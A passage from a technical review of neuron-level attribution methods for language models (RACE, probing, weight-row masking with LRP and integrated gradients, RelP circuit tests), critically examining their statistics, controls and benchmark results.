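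| Observations | Neuron S | Neuron U | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.167 | 0.299 |
| 98,560 | 0.499 | 0.490 | 0.010 |
| 705,426 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.004 |

U still pushes against the module's update half the time, but with 98,560 observations, an average of only about 0.51 is enough for U to rank above S. With that many observations, RACE is almost the same as ranking by the plain mean.

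The penalty is small even for neurons that are inactive on most tokens. Suppose a neuron has the same positive evidence on $m$ tokens and none on the rest. If $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the penalty lowers its mean by a fraction of about $1.645/\sqrt m$, ignoring the prior. A neuron active on 1% of the code tokens (986 tokens) loses about 5%, one active on 270 tokens loses 10%, and one active on ten loses about half. Only neurons active on one or two of the 98,560 tokens drop to zero. The bound therefore guards against scores based on a few tokens, but it does little to enforce the small variance that the definition of consistency requires.

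The paper's appendices fit this analysis. Wang and colleagues changed $\lambda_0$ and $\beta_0$ by factors of up to 1,000 in either direction and varied $\alpha_0$ from 0.5 to 50. The sets of top-1% neurons stayed nearly identical, with an overlap (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) of at least 0.98. They rightly present this as robustness, but it also means the prior has almost no effect on the ranking at these sample sizes. They report that $\gamma$ has little effect on the top neurons too. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.001 nearly doubles the penalty, from 1.64 to 3.09 standard errors. If that hardly changes the order, the original penalty probably didn't change it much either.

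However, when Wang and colleagues suppressed the top neurons from each ranking, the lower bound often did better than the plain mean of the same evidence. Some neurons must have changed places near the cut-off, where scores may be very close, but it is hard to see why such a small penalty would make a large difference.

Penalising the variance directly can cause other problems. Wang and colleagues tried dividing the mean by the standard deviation, which ranked neurons with tiny but steady contributions too high. A neuron with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.001 has a ratio of 10, while neuron S has a ratio of 5. Their lower bound avoids this when data are scarce, because $\beta_0 = 1$ keeps the scale $s_k$ above zero. With 100 observations, the penalty is at least 0.023 for every neuron, which is enough to eliminate the one with a mean of 0.01. With 98,560 observations, this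 minimum is only 0.00002. One could instead use a lower bound on the neuron's next observation, which for large samples is about $\bar e_k - 1.645\,\hat\sigma_k$. This gives 0.34 for S and −2.79 for U, and doesn't change as data accumulate. But it would eliminate every neuron whose standard deviation exceeds about 61% of its mean, which may be most of them.

### Tokens from the same answer

The posterior also treats every token as an independent observation. The 98,560 code tokens come from answers to 378 problems, about 261 tokens per problem, and the mathematics tokens come from answers to 500 problems, about 1,411 tokens per problem. Tokens in one answer share a topic, a format and often variable names, so a neuron active on one token is more likely to be active on the next. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this correlation.

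A standard correction from survey statistics gives an idea of its size. If the correlation between two tokens of the same answer is $r$ and each answer has $m$ tokens, the effective number of observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, an invented value, the 98,560 tokens are equivalent to about 3,650 independent ones. The penalty should then be about five times as large, which would lower neuron U's score from 0.490 to 0.445.

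The correlation can also change the ranking, because it differs between neurons. Suppose one neuron is active on every token of four answers, about 1,040 tokens, and another is active on the same number of tokens spread over all 378 answers. RACE subtracts about 5% from each neuron's score, even though the evidence for the first comes from only four problems. Averaging the evidence within each answer and then fitting the posterior to the 378 averages would lower the first neuron's score by about 82% and the second's still by only about 5%. This would need no extra passes through the model, and it would come closer to what Wang and colleagues mean by consistency across a domain.

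They checked how much the ranking depends on the choice of problems by scoring neurons on smaller sets and comparing the top 1% in each MLP layer with the top 1% from all 378 problems. The overlap was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.82 with 100 and 0.92 with 300. These numbers probably overstate the stability, since each smaller set is part of the full one. Comparing two sets with no problems in common would be a stricter test.

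### A posterior over sets of neurons

RACE gives each neuron its own posterior and scores each neuron separately. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) instead uses Bayesian statistics to find which set of neurons together encodes a property such as grammatical number. The neurons in that paper are the 768 coordinates of the vector that multilingual BERT outputs for each word, not MLP hidden channels.

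The method is a form of probing, in which researchers train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property from the model's internal vectors. Finding the best set of coordinates by brute force would require a separate probe for each of the $2^{768}$ possible sets. Even adding coordinates one at a time, and keeping the best at each step, would take more than 37,000 probes to select 50. Stańczak and colleagues instead train one probe that works with any set. If $h$ is the word's vector, $\pi$ is the property's value (such as singular or plural) and $C$ is the unknown set of coordinates, the model is

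$$p_\theta(\pi \mid h) = \sum_{C} p_\theta(\pi \mid C, h)\,p(C)$$

The prior $p(C)$ gives every set the same probability. The sum has too many terms to compute, so they introduce a simpler distribution over sets, $q(C)$, and maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood. For each labelled word, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(\pi, C \mid h)\big] + H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. In the simpler of their two versions, $q$ includes each coordinate $d$ independently with probability $w_d/(1+w_d)$, and training adjusts the weights $w_d$. The other version first draws the size of the set and then a set of that size. At each training step, they sample five sets, replace the coordinates outside each set with zeros, and adjust the probe to predict the labels from what is left.

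The trained probe then makes it cheap to compare sets. Since the prior is uniform, the posterior probability of a set is proportional to the probability that the probe assigns to the correct labels when it sees only that set:

$$p(C \mid \text{data}) \propto \prod_i p_\theta\big(\pi^{(i)} \mid C, h^{(i)}\big)$$

Stańczak and colleagues start with the best single coordinate and repeatedly add the one that helps most. This search isn't guaranteed to find the best set.

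The two Bayesian methods treat redundancy differently. If two coordinates carry the same information about number, the search picks one, after which the other adds little. RACE would give two neurons with the same output equal scores and list both. The search therefore suits a researcher who wants a small set of coordinates sufficient to read off a property, while RACE suits one who wants to suppress every neuron involved.

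Stańczak and colleagues found that one probe shared across all sets recovers less information than a probe retrained for each set. On six pairs of language and property, with 50 randomly chosen coordinates, the retrained probe recovered 36% of the information about the property and the shared probe 21%. Over all 29 pairs, the shared probe recovered 18% at this size, while the estimates from two earlier methods were negative, meaning that their predictions were worse than guessing from the frequency of each label.

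Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, applied the same probe to 43 languages. They selected 50 coordinates for each property in each language, and two languages shared about 20% of them on average. Random selection from 768 coordinates would give an expected overlap of 6.5%.

### Encoded and used information

A probe can show that a set of coordinates contains information about a property, but the model may not use that information. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested the difference between containing information and using it with the two earlier probing methods, one based on a linear classifier and the other on normal distributions. They also introduced a ranking that needs no probe. It averages each coordinate over the words that share a value of the property, such as past or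 present tense, and ranks the coordinates by the difference between these averages.

They then shifted the selected coordinates of a word's vector toward the mean for another value and checked which word the model predicted. If "sleeps" became "slept", the change had affected only tense. The table gives the share of predictions that changed in this way in multilingual BERT, with the number of coordinates shifted in brackets.

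| Property and layer | Linear probe | Normal-distribution probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The normal-distribution method had usually been the most accurate at predicting the property from a few coordinates, but it did worst here. Antverg and Belinkov attribute part of its earlier success to the probe memorising each word's label. The difference in means generally changed the target property most often and with fewer coordinates, though it also caused more unrelated errors. In a second model, XLM-R, it did about as well as the linear probe.

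The result is encouraging for activation-based rankings, because the difference in means uses only average activations. Unlike mean activation on a single dataset, however, it compares two sets of words that differ in the property of interest. A coordinate that is always large can therefore rank low by the difference in means, even though it would rank near the top by mean activation.

Setting coordinates to zero would have missed most of these effects. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 coordinates with the largest differences in means changed 49% of the model's predictions, while setting the same 50 to zero changed only 1%. In most of their tests, Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 to zero without affecting the output. The remaining coordinates and the later layers apparently compensated for missing values, but not for values shifted toward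 the wrong gender.

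## Masking weight rows in five models

Wang and colleagues test a ranking by suppressing the neurons at its top. Eswar and colleagues test both the top and the bottom by zeroing whole rows of weight matrices in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. A good ranking should put the rows the model needs at the top and those it can do without at the bottom. The study compares seven methods, including AttnLRP and mean activation, but not GxAct or RACE.

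### Two sweeps through each ranking

Three of the methods use attribution: AttnLRP (run with the LXT library), integrated gradients (IG) with 16 steps from zero, and a combination that averages each row's ranks from the other two. The other four rank rows at random, by the average size of their weights, by the average size of their output (mean activation), or with a version of the pruning method Wanda. The methods that need data use up to 128 text samples.

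The attribution target is the next-token loss, the negative log probability of the correct token. Starting from the loss instead of a logit may disadvantage LRP, because relevance then has to pass through the final softmax.

Eswar and colleagues set the rows to zero in steps of 5%, up to 90%, without retraining. They do this in two sweeps, as in the removal tests on input tokens, one starting with the least relevant rows and the other with the most relevant. After each step they measure perplexity on WikiText-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a value of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The validity gap is the perplexity after removing the most relevant rows minus the perplexity after removing the same share of the least relevant rows.

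### Llama 3.1 8B without 30% of its rows

The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6. The table shows results at 30% masking. The gap in loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the second perplexity to the first, calculated here from the published values. Accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks after removing the least relevant rows.

| Method | Perplexity, least relevant removed | Perplexity, most relevant removed | Gap in loss | Accuracy |
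|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10.6 | 10.6 | – | 67.1% |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.17 | 31.6% |
| Weight size | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 0.66 | 30.8% |
| Wanda, adapted | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.00 | 28.5% |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.90 | 29.9% |
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 9.21 | 29.2% |
| IG | 98 | 1.40 million | 9.57 | 38.3% |
| LRP and IG combined | 66 | 1.54 million | 10.06 | 39.2% |

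The attribution methods are far better at finding rows to remove, but even the best of them badly damages the model. Its perplexity of 66 is six times the original, and its accuracy has lost most of its lead over the roughly 30% that ruined models score on these benchmarks. LRP's accuracy is no better than with random masking, although its perplexity of 830 is far lower than the 139,874 for mean activation. Mean activation leaves the model slightly worse than one that gives every token the same probability, which would have a perplexity of about 128,000 because Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about that many tokens.

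Lighter masking is more informative. With 10% of the rows masked, perplexity is 18.3 and accuracy is 58.4% for IG, compared with 219 and 32.5% for LRP. LRP does worst on this model. On the other four, LRP's perplexity at 10% is between 29 and 40, and on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma it is lower than IG's.

The validity gap is a poor summary because it subtracts perplexities that differ by orders of magnitude. Ranking by weight size gets a gap of 976,135 and IG gets 1.40 million. These look similar, although one method leaves a perplexity of about a million and the other leaves 98. The gap in loss properly distinguishes the two methods.

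At 30%, the second sweep is also uninformative, because removing a random 30% of rows destroys the model too. The comparison is fairer at 5%, where removing the top rows by mean activation raises the perplexity to about 715,000, compared with 611,000 for LRP and 653,000 for IG. Removing random rows gave 101 in one sweep and 5,647 in the other. Mean activation is therefore about as good as attribution at finding a group of rows that this model needs. Removing the top 5% by mean activation also wrecks the other four models, but in the Llama and Qwen models this method can't pick out the rows that don't matter.

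Gemma is an exception. Removing the 10% of weight rows ranked lowest by mean activation or Wanda left its perplexity (19.0) and accuracy unchanged, while the attribution methods raised its perplexity to between 36 and 57. But the model had collapsed once masking reached 15% with Wanda and 20% with mean activation.

### Wanda as published and as tested

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed Wanda to remove individual weights. For the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$, the score is

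$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector of input $j$'s values over the sample text. A weight of 0.1 on an input with a typical size of 10 scores higher than a weight of 0.5 on an input with a typical size of 1. Ranking by weight size alone would remove the first, although it contributes twice as much to the output.

Wanda compares weights only within a row and removes the same share from each row. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B this way, and perplexity rose only from 5.68 to 7.26. Comparing weights across a whole layer gave a perplexity of 7.95, and ranking weights by size across a layer gave 17.29.

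Eswar and colleagues score a whole row by adding up its weight scores (with a root mean square in place of the length), then rank all the rows in the model together. The published version of Wanda doesn't rank rows against each other. The sum also ignores signs, so a row can score high even when its inputs nearly cancel and its output is close to zero. The poor results are evidence against this adaptation, but they provide little evidence about how well Wanda prunes weights.

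Ranking the whole model at once also puts mean activation at a disadvantage, because the typical size of a row's output differs between matrices for reasons unrelated to the row's importance. The study's reported overlaps with the random mask imply that adapted Wanda removed about 46% of the attention rows and 25% of the MLP rows in Llama 3.1 8B, while LRP removed about 30% of each. Ranking rows within each matrix would show how much of the activation-based methods' failure comes from this imbalance.

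On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, Wanda's order is correct at 5% masking, but at 30%, masking its "important" rows did less damage than masking its "dispensable" ones. Eswar and colleagues also report that Wanda inverts the order of importance on these two models, based on the 30% result. This seems too strong, because the random order shows the same inversion on four of the five models at 30%, where all these models have already collapsed.

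### Stable rankings that fail the test

Eswar and colleagues checked the ranking for Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the scores from 8 text samples with those from 128. They used the rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, and also measured the overlap between the two sets of rows chosen for removal at 30%.

| Method | Rank correlation | Overlap | Perplexity from 8 samples | Perplexity from 128 samples |
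|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, adapted | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 196,927 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 190,639 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.76 | 123 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.63 | 1,092 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings are also the two that fail. Wanda's score depends heavily on the weights, which are the same whatever text the model reads, and average activation sizes barely change from one sample to the next. Stability shows that a score has little sampling noise, but the score may still measure the wrong quantity. For example, ranking rows by their position in the file would be perfectly stable but useless. The same limitation applies to the overlaps that Wang and colleagues report for RACE when they change the number of problems.

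Instability isn't a sign of a good method either. LRP's selection changes more than IG's and leaves a worse model. But a selection can change without raising the model's perplexity. When Eswar and colleagues computed LRP scores on web text from the C4 corpus instead of WikiText-2, the overlap between the two sets of rows was only 0.65, yet perplexity on WikiText-2 was slightly lower, at 732. For IG, the same change of corpus raised perplexity from 98 to 206.

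### Opposite orders and different depths

On Llama 3.1 8B, attribution rankings are negatively correlated with activation rankings. The rank correlation with mean activation is −0.36 for LRP and −0.44 for IG, and with Wanda it is −0.43 for LRP and −0.58 for IG. LRP and IG correlate with each other at 0.65. The pattern is weaker on Qwen3-8B, where the correlation between LRP and Wanda is −0.06.

Differences between layers can make the correlation between attribution scores and activations negative, even though scores generally grow with the activation when the gradient stays the same. Suppose two rows in an early layer have activations of 1 and 2 and a gradient of 1, while two rows in a late layer have activations of 10 and 20 and a gradient of 0.01. Multiplying activation by gradient gives scores of 1, 2, 0.1 and 0.2. Within each layer, the row with the higher activation also has the higher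 score, but the rank correlation over all four rows is −0.6.

The depth profiles fit this explanation. LRP and IG assign most importance to the early and middle layers, while weight size and Wanda assign more to the late ones. Mean activation has a flatter profile on Llama 3.1 8B. When each method removes its least relevant rows first, the methods therefore remove rows at quite different depths, and damage in an early layer passes through every later one. Correlations computed within each layer would show how much the methods disagree about rows at the same depth.

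The layer-matched controls address this for the attribution methods. Each control removes the same number of rows from each layer as the method did, but picks them at random. The table gives perplexities at 30% masking.

| Model | Method | Rows the method chose | Random rows, same number per layer | Fully random rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LRP | 830 | 459 | 762,286 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IG | 98 | 1,301 | 762,286 |
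| Qwen3-8B | LRP | 724 | 649 | 7.19 million |
| Qwen3-8B | IG | 229 | 3,239 | 7.19 million |

On both models, masking random rows did less damage than masking the rows LRP chose when the number of rows per layer was the same. At this masking rate, LRP's whole advantage over fully random selection comes from how many rows it takes from each layer. IG's choice of rows within layers does matter, since random rows with the same per-layer counts leave perplexity 13 to 14 times as high. But more than 70% of IG's improvement in loss over fully random rows comes from how it allocates rows to layers.

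The structure of gated MLPs makes it harder to explain why masking by LRP leaves a worse model than its control does. Zeroing either the gate row or the linear-input row disables a hidden channel, so masking 30% of rows at random disables $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$ of the channels. AttnLRP's product rule gives the two factors equal relevance. If the study scores each row by the relevance of its output, LRP masks both rows of a channel together and disables only about 30% of the channels, fewer than the control does.

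### The size of the LRP–IG intersection

Another control removes only the rows that fall in the lowest 30% under both LRP and IG. With these rows removed, Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 10.73, almost the same as the intact model's 10.58. Because a row must be in both lists, the control removes fewer than 30% of the rows, so the result doesn't show that 30% can be removed with little effect. The published table gives no row counts, so the number removed has to be inferred from other figures in the study.

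At 30% masking, LRP and IG have an overlap of about 0.49, which means their lists share about 20% of all rows. Consistent with this, 65.9% of the rows that the combined ranking removes at 30% are in both lists, which is 19.8% of the model's rows, or about 272,000. The fair comparison is therefore with 20% masking, where the combination has a perplexity of 30.0 and IG has 39.0.

The combination's lowest 5% of rows should all lie inside the intersection, because their average rank is within the lowest 10%, so neither rank can be above 20%. Removing that 5% raises the perplexity to 12.6, yet removing the whole intersection, about four times as many rows, reportedly leaves it at 10.73. Removing more rows can sometimes undo damage, but the mask was more likely smaller than its description implies. The 10.73 figure should not be relied on until someone reports how many rows were removed.

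Similar doubts apply to Eswar and colleagues' conclusion that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal than rows on which they agree. They removed the rows that were in LRP's list but not in IG's, got a perplexity of 28.0, and compared this with the combination's perplexity of 66 at 30% masking. By the same arithmetic, however, the disagreement mask covers only about 10% of the rows, and removing 10% with the combination gives a perplexity of 16.2.

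### Removing rows to install refusal

In the second test, the refusal experiment, Eswar and colleagues zero the rows that promote compliance with harmful requests. They use 64 matched pairs of harmful and benign prompts and test five domains: hate, crime, adult content, medical and legal.

From the margin between refusal and compliance openings, they take each row's contribution to compliance and average it separately over the harmful and the benign prompts. They convert both averages to percentile ranks within each layer, and the final score is

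$$S_i = \hat I_i^{\text{harmful}} - \hat I_i^{\text{benign}} - \lambda\,\hat I_i^{\text{text}}$$

where the last term is the row's percentile rank for ordinary text and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect such rows. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a row with ranks of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.40 scores 0.45. A row that promotes compliance with everything might have ranks of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, and scores −0.43. Without the subtraction it would have been near the top of the list, and removing it would have made the model refuse harmless requests as well.

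On Llama 3.1 8B, masking the rows chosen by either attribution method, or by the two combined, raised refusal of harmful hate and crime prompts to between 82% and 95%. The unedited model refused 49% of the hate prompts, and masking the rows chosen by mean activation lowered this to 12%. Mean activation uses the unsigned size of a row's output, so it can't distinguish rows that promote compliance from rows that promote refusal.

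LRP compares much better with the layer-matched controls here than in the perplexity test. Each control mask removes as many randomly chosen rows from each layer as the LRP mask does, and the table gives the average of three control masks. The unedited model scored 51.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Domain | Rows removed | Refusal, LRP rows | Refusal, random rows in same layers | Perplexity, LRP | GSM8K, LRP |
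|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% | 13 | 29% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 13 | 19% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% | 13 | 23% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 40 | 0% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 50 | 0% |

The choice of rows clearly matters, but the edits also damage unrelated abilities, even when perplexity hardly changes. The crime edit lowers the model's mathematics score by nearly two thirds, and the medical and legal edits destroy its mathematical ability. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in models that reason step by step, where pruning by attribution to the answer token severely damaged reasoning but barely changed perplexity.

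The models refused at most 10% of the matched benign prompts in all but one case, partly because Eswar and colleagues set that limit. They tried 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and the share of rows, and kept the one with the most refusals of harmful prompts among those within the limit. They appear to have chosen it using the same test prompts that they report, so the rates are somewhat optimistic, though neighbouring settings were usually only 10 to 20 points lower. On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the attribution methods raised refusals from about 30% to between 57% and 88%.

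On Llama 3.1 8B, gate and linear-input rows make up 78% of LRP's top rows for refusal and 67% of all rows in the model, so refusal is only slightly concentrated in the MLP. The study also describes refusal as concentrated there, based on the 78% figure.

### Different rows with the same effect

LRP and IG both install refusal, but they select mostly different rows. In every model and domain, 3–6% of the rows in either method's top 1% appear in both. That is about ten times what chance would give, and it means the methods share roughly 6–11% of each list. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows are each enough to change it.

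Suppose four rows each add 1 to the margin for complying, and the model refuses once the margin falls by 2. Masking any two of the four is then enough to cause a refusal, so two methods could pick pairs with no row in common and both succeed. Their success wouldn't show that either had found the mechanism, and a low overlap between their rankings wouldn't show that one of them is wrong. Consistent with this, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* could not localise causal importance to groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single units cancel.

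The better method also changed with the model. IG produced more refusals than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two small Llama models. On Llama 3.1 8B, IG led in three of five domains, but in one of those only by exceeding the limit on benign refusals. On Qwen3-8B, LRP led in three of five, but its lead in the medical domain was only two prompts (66.6% against 66.2%). These results are better described as IG losing its advantage in larger models than as a clean reversal between families, since the change had already appeared within the Llama family.

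Eswar and colleagues explain the pattern by depth, arguing that the better method is the one that selects rows in the layers where the model computes refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, 44% of LRP's top rows for hate are in the last third of the layers and 40% of IG's are in the first third, while on Qwen both methods favour early layers. Without an independent measurement of where the model computes refusal, their explanation could fit any result.

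### Masking and the training distribution

Weight rows are never zeroed during training, so zeroing 30% of them may produce internal states so unusual that the resulting perplexity reflects this more than the importance of the rows. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists such artefacts as a weakness of causal interventions in general.

The comparison between methods partly answers this objection, because every method zeroes the same share of rows in the same model. Masking alone therefore can't explain why one choice of rows leaves a perplexity of 98 and another 139,874. The layer-matched controls extend this argument to masks with the same distribution of rows across layers. Eswar and colleagues warn against treating the most extreme perplexities as measurements, and read them only as a sign that the model has collapsed.

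But the shift may differ between methods. IG measures from a zero baseline, which suits an intervention that sets rows to zero. Replacing each row's output with its mean would have little effect where that output hardly varies, and could change how the methods rank. Retraining after each removal would let the model adapt to the missing rows, but the test would then measure what the model can relearn instead of what it uses now.

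Comparisons between models are less reliable. *Robust Infidelity* (2023), a study of text classifiers, found that measures based on repeated masking are generally unsuitable for comparing models, because models respond differently to masked input. A larger validity gap on Gemma than on Llama may reflect how each model breaks down under masking, and is weak evidence of how well IG works on either.

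The refusal experiment shows that removing certain rows is enough to produce refusal, but Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also produce refusals in other ways. The classifier that counts refusals responds to typical opening phrases, and the attribution target consists of such phrases, so an edit could score well by changing only how replies begin. This is less likely because the edited models refused 76–98% of prompts in the hate and crime groups of SorryBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. A judge that checks whole replies for harmful content would settle whether the edits change more than the opening.

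## Tests of whether selected neurons reproduce a prediction

Masking weight rows shows how much a model depends on them, but not whether the highest-ranked units could produce an answer without the rest. Circuit tests check both. A circuit is a small set of units that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for some behaviour. The researcher disables everything outside the circuit to see whether the model still makes the same prediction, then disables only the circuit to see whether the model stops making it.

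### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues disable neurons by mean replacement, setting each one to its average activation over a dataset. Let $m(C)$ be the average attribution target when only the neurons in circuit $C$ keep their normal activations. If $M$ contains every neuron, $\varnothing$ contains none and $\bar C$ contains all neurons outside the circuit, then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

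A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name.

Suppose the intact model's margin for the correct verb is 4, and the margin falls to 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average. If keeping only the circuit gives a margin of 3.65, faithfulness is $3.15/3.5 = 0.9$. If disabling only the circuit leaves a margin of 1.2, completeness is $0.7/3.5 = 0.2$. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the neurons outside the circuit normally lower the margin.

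Together, the two tests can detect redundancy. In the saturated pair from earlier, $z = \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$ and both activations are 1. If the average activations are zero, a circuit with only neuron 1 has a faithfulness of 1, because that neuron alone keeps $z$ at 1. But its completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, because neuron 2 keeps $z$ at 1 when neuron 1 is disabled. Only the circuit with both neurons passes both tests.

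### RelP as the gradient of a linearised model

Arora and colleagues choose neurons with integrated gradients (IG) and with relevance patching (RelP). Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues developed RelP at about the same time (*RelP*, 2025). RelP computes an ordinary gradient on a simplified copy of the model. To make the copy, the researcher runs the model normally on one prompt, then treats the normalising factors, the attention weights and the sigmoid inside each Swish function as constants. The copy gives the same output as the original on that prompt, but its normalisation and attention are linear.

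Gradients work well on linear functions. If $f(x) = \sum_i c_i x_i$, then multiplying each input by its derivative gives $c_i x_i$, and these scores add up to $f(x)$. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the derivative along a path, but the derivative of a linear function is the same everywhere, so IG from zero gives the same scores as a single gradient.

The gated MLP still contains a product. With its sigmoid frozen at $s$, a neuron's activation is

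$$a_k = s\,(g_k \cdot x)(u_k \cdot x)$$

As in the earlier example $z = pq$, multiplying each input by its derivative and adding up the results gives twice the output, here $2a_k$, so a path through three gated MLPs would count eight times. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each of these products. The score of a neuron is then

$$\mathrm{RelP}_k = (a_k - a_k^0)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{lin}}}{\partial a_k}$$

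where $m_{\text{lin}}$ is the attribution target computed by the linearised copy, with the halved gradients.

With a reference of zero, RelP's score is an LRP relevance score. RelP handles normalisation, Swish and products as AttnLRP does, but it treats the attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. Both RelP and CP-LRP therefore miss neurons that act only by changing where later heads attend.

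Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with ordinary attribution patching on 100 prompts for indirect object identification (IOI), using eight models from four families. They correlated each method's estimates with the effects of real patches. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They scored each module's whole output by summing the scores of its coordinates. Replacing a whole MLP output is a much larger change than replacing one neuron's activation, so a linear estimate can be further off, and the gap between the methods may be smaller for single neurons.

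### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested circuits of neurons on a benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Each item pairs a prompt with a version in which one noun switches between singular and plural, so the correct verb form also changes.

| Sentence type | Prompt | Correct verb | Verb after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
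| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The attribution target is the logit margin between the two verb forms. For each sentence type, Arora and colleagues scored every neuron on 300 pairs, took the top $k$ as the circuit, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs. Repeating this for many values of $k$ gives a curve for each measure. As the circuit grows, faithfulness should rise to 1 and completeness should fall to 0, and a better ranking reaches those values with fewer neurons.

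RelP did better than IG in almost every comparison. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position. With about 200 MLP neurons, RelP's circuits had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, while IG needed more neurons to do as well. IG also took ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP.

Part of IG's disadvantage could come from the version the paper used. The paper's formula moves one neuron along the path while the others stay fixed, but ten backward passes are enough only if the code moves many neurons together. The appendix describes two other versions that move the model's inputs instead. One, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the neuron's change during that step and adds the results. The other averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change. If a neuron's activation rises by 3 while the gradient is 1 and by another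 1 while the gradient is 0, conductance gives $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 3$, whereas the other version gives $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. Because the versions can give different scores, poor results for one are only weak evidence against the others.

The study also compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions, called features, chosen from a larger set. With IG, SAE features gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP neurons did. RelP closed this gap, mainly by improving the neuron circuits. In tests with IG on two Gemma 2 models, neurons were also competitive with SAE features.

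The comparison may even favour SAEs, because Arora and colleagues let a circuit include an SAE's reconstruction error as a single unit, although the error is a full vector. *Sparse Feature Circuits* warns that these errors can't be compared fairly with neurons, and also reports results without them. Its crowdworkers found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons, but according to Arora and colleagues, earlier circuit studies of this kind treated output coordinates, rather than hidden channels, as neurons.

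The attention heads keep working in this test, and the disabled neurons still contribute their averages, so near-perfect scores don't show that 200 neurons can produce the verb by themselves. If those averages come from similar sentences, they carry everything the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The circuit then only has to supply what varies, which is whether the noun is singular or plural.

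The agreement test also leaves out plain GxAct, so it can't show how much of RelP's success depends on linearising the model. The appendix has some evidence on this from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. The score is the distance between faithfulness and 1, averaged over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies an ordinary gradient by the difference between activations on two prompts. The two columns before the average cover easy and hard science questions.

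| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, one gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP, IG over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP, IG over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

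RelP's average score on this benchmark ties with the ordinary gradient's, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method. The ordinary gradient did better on two of the five tasks, and they report only the best of several RelP variants. On large components, linearising the model therefore brought no clear benefit over a single ordinary gradient. Nobody has run the same comparison on the neuron circuits.

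### An 18-neuron circuit in Pythia-1B

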